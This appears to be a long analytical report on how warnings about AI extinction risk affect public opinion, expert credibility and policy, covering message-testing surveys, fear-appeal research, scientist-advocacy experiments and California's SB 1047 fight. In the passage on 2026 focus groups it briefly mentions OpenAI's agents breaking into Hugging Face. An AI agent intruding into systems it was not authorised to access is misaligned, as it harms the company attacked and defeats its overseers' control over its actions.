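Concern about other threats may also crowd out concern about extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement. The most common reason was that they had other priorities, and many of this group said other threats were more imminent. Fewer respondents, 23.4%, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

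### Messages that people would act on

A warning can fail to prompt action even if it doesn't reduce people's other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a test of this from October 2025. Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

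Respondents compared the messages using maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 of these questions and so saw a given message three or four times. Unlike the rating scales in the Zurich experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages.

Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This is some evidence against the view that the public ignores all catastrophic threats, although an attack with such weapons is a more familiar threat than extinction from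 AI.

The ranking compares the six themes with each other and does not measure how persuasive each would be on its own. Each theme also had only three sentences, so a single sentence could change its score considerably. In the mental health theme, one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average. Without it, respondents picked the theme's messages as best and as worst about equally often. The low score for extinction could likewise be partly due to the particular sentences used.

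Trippenbach and his co-authors propose three psychological barriers to explain the result. The first is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on to what they already believe. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, which makes a scenario of self-improving AI feel unrealistic. The third is the lack of a personal reference point. People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

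The paper acknowledges that it takes these explanations from other fields and has not tested them on messages about AI. It also discusses a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and still moved the public. It responds that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima from school, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This response supports the explanation based on personal reference points but weakens the one based on mortality avoidance, because people with such memories should have found the film harder to face.

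Focus groups from the summer of 2026 also suggest that the missing reference point matters. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious played scripts to conservative and liberal men and women, who used a dial to register their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

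The two rounds are hard to compare directly because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between them. It added an acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious does not state how many people took part. Still, the finding fits the paper's argument that concrete cases persuade better than abstract ones, and it qualifies the ranking of themes. The extinction theme may have done badly in October 2025 partly because campaigners had no comparable incident to point to. Campaigners cannot arrange such incidents, but the August participants learned of this one only because somebody told them about it.

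The July participants also supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. A group that wants such measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. MIRI probably does need to, because it wants a worldwide halt and few people would accept so drastic a measure to protect jobs.

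Campaigning organisations have an interest in these results. Two of the paper's authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public around everyday harms. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their result supports Seismic's strategy, although they take extinction seriously and had no obvious wish for extinction to come last.

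Other message tests have drawn the same suspicion. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) argues that a survey on AI by Blue Rose Research (2026) tested Democratic messages with leading questions and false choices. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, is hardly neutral either, since it calls the survey "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda". The Zurich experiments are easier to check for bias because their hypotheses and data are public.

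### Persuasion, backfire and fear

Longer texts can change opinions within a single session. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no immediate effect. But they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms, and compared their answers before and after reading.

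These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and lost some confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning the data fit a change that many times better than no change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about whether humans might lose control of AI. The readers thus thought worse of AI without clearly accepting the danger that matters most to the campaigners. On whether AI will replace human workers, the data fit no change about seven times better than a change.

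The comparison has no control group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the change in questions rather than the articles. The result on society is more reliable because it is based on one simple question and has a very large Bayes factor.

A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 produced a more favourable result for extinction messages. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35 more, and then took questions. They asked attendees for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment,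 assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same range both times, 29 gave a higher one afterwards and 6 gave a lower one. The median rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a shift of one range in the middle answer raised the median by 20 points.

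| Familiarity with the topic before the talk | Respondents | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if arguments mainly change the views of people who have not heard them before. The two experts who moved down are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

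These respondents were also very unlike the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question was 5%, though that question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. About half of the roughly 180 people in the hall did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The survey shows that people who choose to listen can become more worried, but not how sceptical strangers would react.

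A well-known experiment used to support critics who expect sceptics to respond to a message by believing the opposite. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave participants mock news stories containing a false claim, in some cases followed by a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found no such effect. This removes the main general reason to expect that people will believe the opposite of what they hear, but it does not prove that warnings about AI are safe, because correcting a factual error is different from warning about the future. The AI experiments show no average backfire either, although an average can hide a minority who react that way.

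Research on fear has had similar results. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a normal distribution, the average person who received such a message scored higher than about 61% of those who did not. The paper found no conditions under which the messages backfired, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally shut out reminders of death.

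Messages about a danger worked better when they also told people what they could do about it. Much of this research concerns health, where a frightened person can get vaccinated or stop smoking. Nobody can protect their family from extinction by acting alone, so a warning about AI has to offer a less direct action, such as demanding a law from a representative. The Engagious script ends with specific policies, so listeners at least have something to ask for.

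### From a survey to a campaign

None of the AI studies asked the same people again weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the effect lasted. The studies may overstate the long-term effect, because a change of opinion may fade within days. They may also understate it because, as Hou and colleagues point out, repeated exposure over a longer period may have effects that one reading does not.

Researchers also pay participants to read, whereas a campaign has to find its own audience. The newsletter Weekend Reading criticises political message testing in general for ignoring how messages spread. If a campaign reached one adult in ten and moved each of them by the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi measured, the national average would rise by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale. A message that scores badly in a test may still have a larger effect if many more people share it. One word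 in the title of Drew Spartz's video changed its audience by an amount that no ranking of themes would have predicted.

Outside experiments, people who hear a warning also hear replies to it. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants warnings and others good news, but no group read both. Engagious did test an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. But a well-funded opponent would rewrite the weak passages and test them again, as Engagious did with its own.

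Evidence about action is weaker still. Respondents in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* said what would make them act, which doesn't show that they would. Its focus groups also cast some doubt on the winning theme, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A stronger test would be to send different messages to comparable groups and count the letters each group sends to legislators.

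The largest gap in these experiments is salience, or how much priority people give AI over other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. One voter in four thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely gave priority to other issues. The Zurich experiments mainly measured the kind of belief that these voters already have. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* asked people to choose between messages about AI, but not between AI and other concerns such as rent.

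## Experiments on whether campaigning costs experts their credibility

A warning can persuade people and still damage the organisation that gives it. Many AI safety groups also do research or advise governments. An official who cannot check technical advice has to rely on the adviser's competence and impartiality. If the adviser also runs a public campaign, the official may suspect them of shaping the advice to suit the campaign. Groups can also lose trust because their predictions fail or because violent people adopt their cause, but the objection about impartiality would hold even if every warning were correct and every supporter peaceful.

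The public decides whether to believe an expert's warning, policymakers decide whose advice to ask for, and fellow researchers decide whose results to take seriously. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the risk that campaigning might lower the credibility of science with the public from the risk that it might make colleagues doubt a scientist can still produce objective knowledge. A group that campaigns could therefore gain credibility with one audience while losing it with another.

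### Scientists who recommend policies

Climate scientists have worried for years that campaigning could damage their credibility, and experiments on the question offer a useful comparison for AI safety. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) reports an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran in the summer of 2014. One of the team also described it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults each read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work on climate change.

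The post came in six versions, ranging from reporting to advocacy. In the most neutral, Wilson reported a finding, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide passing 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, or called for action without naming a policy. In the strongest, he recommended a specific measure, either limiting emissions from coal plants or building more nuclear plants. Participants then rated his credibility and that of scientists in general.

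Only the nuclear version lowered Wilson's ratings, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the loss as slight. The call for limits on coal plants did not noticeably lower them, and ratings of the scientific community hardly changed. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, apparently because he talked about climate change at all.

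The sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of credibility. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* reports 1,235 participants, or about 206 per version if the groups were equal. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a loss of 0.1.

The test was also mild, because participants saw only a single post, which is easy to ignore, and never saw the interview Wilson mentioned in it. Kotcher's team did not test rallies, civil disobedience or openly partisan statements. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but cautioned, in the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that they were not a "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

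Several of the same researchers later tested newspaper articles. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans an extract from an op-ed by Wilson on one of four subjects. Some participants read only about a danger, such as flu. Others also read a mild proposal, such as a law to put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, or a controversial one, such as a law requiring every American to be vaccinated against flu each year. The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only described the danger. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

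| Subject | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal | How controversial a pilot group found the latter (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | 3.17 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 | 3.50 |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 | 3.82 |
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | 4.10 |

Compulsory flu vaccination was the only proposal that clearly reduced Wilson's credibility, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while three others increased it. Among the controversial proposals, the more controversial the pilot group found a proposal, the less credible Wilson was after making it. Four topics are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Kotcher's result on nuclear power. In both experiments, the loss of credibility depended on what the scientist recommended, and making a recommendation did not in itself reduce credibility.

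Beall and colleagues discovered afterwards that they had mislabelled the credibility scale, with seven numbers printed between eight buttons. Every group saw the same faulty scale, so the comparisons between groups are probably still valid, though the exact effect sizes are less certain. The effects were partly explained by what participants thought Wilson's motives were, especially whether he wanted to serve the public and whether he wanted to persuade it.

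### A journal that endorsed a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president over Donald Trump. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021 Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and the rest to read about *Nature*'s new visual design. The table shows how reading about the endorsement changed trust, in standard deviations, with asterisks again marking significant changes.

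| Statement that participants rated | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is informed when it gives advice | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased on contentious issues | −0.63* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are informed when they give advice | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased on contentious issues | −0.16* | +0.02 |

Trust rose much less among Biden supporters than it fell among Trump supporters. In a public split evenly between the two groups, average trust in *Nature*'s knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations. The endorsement also gave the journal no influence over the election, since participants who read it thought no better of Biden and no worse of Trump than those who had not.

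People sometimes express hostility in a survey that they would not act on, so Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. The Delta variant was spreading through the United States at the time, so participants had good reason to want the information. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

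Among Trump supporters, the loss was two to three times as large for those who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* "not likely at all" as for those who had been sure of one. Zhang infers that people learned something new about the journal and revised their opinion of it, rather than just reacting to a reminder of politics.

Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*'s credibility. They found weaker evidence that the damage spread to scientists in general, which is the result that matters most to anyone who fears that one campaigning group will discredit a whole field. Zhang questioned participants only once, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

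### Why an endorsement costs more

Zhang explains the difference from Kotcher's experiment using a scale Donner proposed. At one end, scientists report facts. The further along the scale they are, the more they judge what people ought to do and the more they risk alienating those who disagree. Supporting a specific policy is partway along, and telling people how to vote is near the far end.

The scale cannot be the whole explanation. Laws about hand-washing signs and compulsory vaccination are both specific policies, but only advocating the second harmed Wilson's credibility. Listeners may care less about how far a scientist goes than about whether the scientist seems to be on their side. Many Trump voters can tolerate a scientist who wants cleaner power plants, but when *Nature* endorses Biden, they can plainly see that the journal opposes their choice. *Values in environmental research*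 supports this reading. In its two experiments, scientists who stated their values tended to become less credible, but the response depended partly on whether the listener shared those values.

Some commentators took Zhang's result as proof that the public wants science free of values. *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal* (2023), by a philosopher of science, argues that the endorsement did not violate that ideal, so a violation cannot explain the loss of trust. The experiments on Wilson also count against the commentators' interpretation, because a public that objected to values as such would have rated him less credible for most of his proposals.

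None of this evidence isolates the effect of partisanship. Zhang studied a famous journal, Kotcher studied an unknown individual, and their participants read different texts about different subjects. Zhang suggests a cleaner test, in which *Nature* would make the same criticism of the Trump administration without endorsing anyone. If trust fell just as far, the cause would be the criticism rather than the endorsement.

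Disruptive protest may damage a scientist's credibility less than one might expect. The Psychologist summarises a study of a scientist who took part in disruptive climate activism, and calls the results encouraging for scientists considering becoming more active. However, the participants were students and the scientist had a man's name. The researchers suspected that a woman might lose credibility by doing the same.

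If these findings carry over to AI, an organisation that petitions for compulsory safety tests should lose little credibility with the public. Demanding a worldwide halt could damage its credibility more, depending on how controversial people find the demand. Supporting one party's candidates would do the most damage, nearly all of it among the other party's voters.

### What people say they want from scientists

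Experiments with invented scientists measure reactions to particular statements. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) measured general trust in scientists in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. They surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low.

Most respondents accepted a public role for scientists, and 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with such statements, so not everyone who didn't object approved. According to SciTechDaily's *Global Trust in Science Is Stronger Than Expected*, 52% wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking.

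This result is evidence against the idea that people think experts should stay out of politics. It does not contradict Zhang, because people can approve of advocacy in principle and still resent it when it serves the other side. Cologna and colleagues also found that right-leaning people and conservatives tended to disapprove of scientists' engagement in policy, while people who already trusted scientists strongly favoured it. Experts who campaign therefore risk losing the most credibility among the people who were already least inclined to listen to them.

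Distrust of the speaker is also different from distrust of the technology. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Amodei's warnings make the whole AI industry seem unsafe. She points out that airlines dropped the word "safety" from their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. Amodei has blamed the public's low opinion of AI on the industry's failure to deliver enough of its promised benefits. No experiment supports either explanation. If Gioino is right, the warnings are bad for a company that sells AI, but a group that wants people to be wary of AI would count the same result as a success.

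### Fellow researchers

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, published *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024. It reports 17 interviews with people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, as extinction from AI was becoming a public issue. One question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

Six of the 17 interviewees thought the community communicated badly with the wider world, and four said that some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird. Their examples included Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong and PauseAI's protests, which might put people off. Evan Hubinger criticised the AI company Conjecture for opposing sensible policies because they did not go far enough. Three interviewees thought calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause.

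But other complaints were more common. Nine interviewees criticised the field's reliance on long theoretical arguments, and eight called it too insular. Two of those eight objected to jargon that can make the community sound like a cult, such as "p(doom)", a speaker's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Campaigning did not cause these problems, and plainer public communication might reduce them.

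Some interviewees wanted more public campaigning. Three said that the movement had long underestimated its chances of winning over the public and getting policies passed. David Krueger thought people were too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention. Richard Ngo blamed the loss of trust on the inside game. He said the movement raises money, places its people in influential jobs and keeps information secret, which outsiders cannot easily tell from a bid for power. If he is right, a group that avoids publicity to protect its reputation may damage it. Ngo recommended that the movement gain legitimacy by being open and informing the public of the risks.

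The counts give only a rough idea of opinion, because the interviewer did not raise every theme with everyone. If four people called some voices too extreme, the other 13 did not necessarily disagree. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised it. Everyone interviewed also took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews cannot show what AI researchers outside the field think of its campaigners.

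The 2023 survey of AI researchers does not fill this gap, because its question about extinction covered the danger, not the people who warn of it. A researcher can think the risk is small but respect those who take it seriously, as Andrew Ng does, or think the risk is real but find the campaigners embarrassing. A direct test would be to show researchers the same technical paper, attributed either to an organisation that campaigns or to one that doesn't, and ask them to judge its quality.

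### Policymakers

None of these studies questioned legislators or their staff, the audience that matters most to an advisory group. Policymakers may react differently from survey participants because they meet the same advisers repeatedly and can remember whether earlier advice was good, so they have less need to judge an organisation by its public statements. They may also value an adviser who can draw voters' attention to a bill they support. But a politician whom a campaign has attacked has a more personal reason for resentment than a Trump supporter reading about *Nature*.

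Accounts from people who lobby governments conflict. The CeSIA co-founder advises against blunt messages, but Nate Soares found lawmakers eager to hear a blunt message in September 2026. His meetings followed the incidents with OpenAI's agents, so they do not show that blunt campaigning is harmless in ordinary times. The standing of AI safety groups in Washington in 2025 is not a better test, because a new administration had changed what officials wanted to hear.

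Zhang's vaccine articles suggest a better experiment. Researchers could offer staff in legislative offices briefings on the same AI bill from two comparable organisations, tell a random half of the offices that one of the organisations runs public campaigns, and count the requests for each briefing in both groups.

### Scientists and advocacy groups

Kotcher, Beall, Zhang and Cologna all studied established scientists or their institutions. These scientists start with a good deal of trust, and the public expects them to inform rather than persuade. An advocacy group usually has less trust to lose, and its audience already knows it wants something. Kotcher's experiment did not cover advocacy by an institution, which might have produced a different reaction, according to Eos. Zhang leaves open whether the damage to *Nature* would extend to other kinds of organisation.

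Expectations may matter as much as the starting level of trust. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, in which a persuasive message from climate scientists lowered trust among people who believed that such scientists aim to inform, but raised it among people who believed that they aim to persuade. Trump supporters who were surprised by *Nature*'s endorsement also lost more trust. Together, these results suggest that PauseAI, which has never claimed to be neutral, risks little credibility by organising another protest, while a research institute that has spent years presenting itself as an impartial adviser would risk much more with its first campaign.

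## California's SB 1047 and the opposition it aroused

The Center for AI Safety, which does research as well as campaigning, put its standing with policymakers at risk in 2024 when its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill meant to stop AI from causing catastrophes. In California a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or promotes a legislator's bill. The other sponsors were Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group, and the bill's author was State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after companies, investors, researchers and members of Congress campaigned against it. Some critics see the opposition as a backlash against talk of catastrophe. Defenders answer that any rule that cost AI companies money would have met the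 same resistance.

### What the bill required

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the June version of the bill, which covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power. That number of operations was roughly ten times what any model of the time had used. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and set up a way to shut it down.

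Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that an AI system committed on its own.

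Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire outside auditors and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. California's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

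Supporters argued that the possible disaster was large enough to justify these duties. The committee's analysis opens with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warn of human extinction, and it quotes both open letters of 2023. This is a rare case in which the campaigners' message can be traced into a legislature's own documents. CalMatters (2024) reports that Ari Kagan, a start-up founder who backed the bill, told lawmakers it would prevent an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

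The bill's own language was more restrained. Its findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction. Legislators could vote for it without believing that AI might kill everyone, but they did have to accept rules against a danger that existing models probably did not pose.

### From the Senate to the veto

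Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The votes listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* show that opposition grew over the summer.

| Date in 2024 | Who voted | For | Against | Share of votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 | 10% |
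| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 | 21% |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 | 25% |
| 29 August | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 | 23% |

The two Senate votes make the best comparison because committees have different members. Between May and August, support fell by only two votes, while opposition rose from one to nine. Six more senators voted in August, so much of the change may have come from senators who had not voted in May.

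Opposition grew even as the bill became milder. In August Wiener accepted a long list of amendments, which Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund summarised in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The state would no longer create a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a standard already familiar to courts, which replaced the "reasonable assurance" required in earlier drafts. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill. One amendment made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols, with redactions.

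Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and he asked for rules based more firmly on evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Overriding the veto would have required two thirds of each house, and the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that.

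Few supporters believed this explanation. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. Only weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz suspected that the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. Nobody outside the governor's office can be sure, but neither Newsom nor Mowshowitz suggests that Newsom thought the danger was imaginary. He came closest when he demanded evidence, as some of the bill's opponents had also done.

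### The opponents

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations argued that SB 1047 would hold back innovation and weaken California's position by regulating how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them. OpenAI added that national security was better left to the federal government. Wiener answered in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill.

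Anthropic moved toward supporting the bill after the August amendments. Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) also lists Elon Musk as a cautious supporter.

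Investors fought more openly than most companies. Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each sent an open letter that hundreds of start-ups also signed, according to From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporters' account, describes Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as especially public and confrontational.

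Some of the opponents' claims were misleading. The Nation (2024) rejected the warning that founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes. That fear probably came from a provision that punished false certificates of compliance as perjury. The August amendments removed this provision. The law covered models that cost over $100 million, so it posed little direct threat to start-ups. But many start-ups built on models that larger companies released openly, and those companies might stop releasing models if they became liable for what others did with them.

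Researchers disagreed about SB 1047, so legislators who wanted to follow the experts had to choose which ones. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Andrew Ng opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

Democrats in Congress were the most awkward opponents for Wiener. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to him on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported AI regulation in principle, but thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and paid too little attention to misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She also noted that standard tests for critical harm did not yet exist, and feared the bill would harm open models and the state's economy.

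A week later Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that they, too, criticised its focus on the most extreme harms. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

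Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state Assembly that the amendments were great improvements, but they still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. They doubted that the evidence justified such a restrictive law and thought California should defer to Congress. They liked three parts of the bill: CalCompute, whistleblower protections and the new public reporting requirement.

### Doomers and their donors

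Other opponents attacked the people behind the bill. Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has existential risk as one of its main causes. The best known of these donors was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

In October 2023, before SB 1047 existed, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network drew Congress towards remote catastrophes and towards rules that would favour the leading companies. Outside bodies have paid for scientific fellows in Congress for decades, but this arrangement attracted press interest because the money came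 from one donor with a strong view of the risks.

That coverage hurt the inside game. The fellows had worked quietly, without a public campaign, but still came under suspicion. Richard Ngo blamed this kind of distrust on the inside game.

In 2024 opponents made the same argument against SB 1047. In Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that "doomers" had led almost all the early groups working on AI policy, and that legislators took their guidance because nobody else showed up. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan of Y Combinator replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the movement. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* blamed billionaires' money and one-sided stories for swaying lawmakers. After the veto, From the New World linked the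 Center for AI Safety to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist imprisoned for fraud.

Pirate Wires' *California's Controversial AI Bill* suggested that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, might profit from a law his organisation had helped to write. It reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, which it described as an AI safety compliance company. It also said that Open Philanthropy had granted the center about $10 million. Gray Swan replied that it would never audit compliance and that its business did not depend on the bill, but announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

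This charge would have been just as damaging if Hendrycks had never mentioned extinction. The "doomer" label depends more on the message, because people who use it treat fear of catastrophe as a reason to distrust whoever expresses it. It is doubtful how much either one influenced the outcome. Newsom's veto message and the letters from Lofgren and Eshoo mention neither "doomers" nor donors, and Lofgren told Wiener that she was confident of his good intentions. Politicians may leave such suspicions out of official letters, but these letters did include the opponents' economic arguments and the complaint about hypothetical risks.

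### Washington in 2025

Safety groups lost ground in Washington after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also warned governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, whose guidance Newsom had relied on in his veto message. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, attacked the effective altruist money behind safety groups. In October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators.

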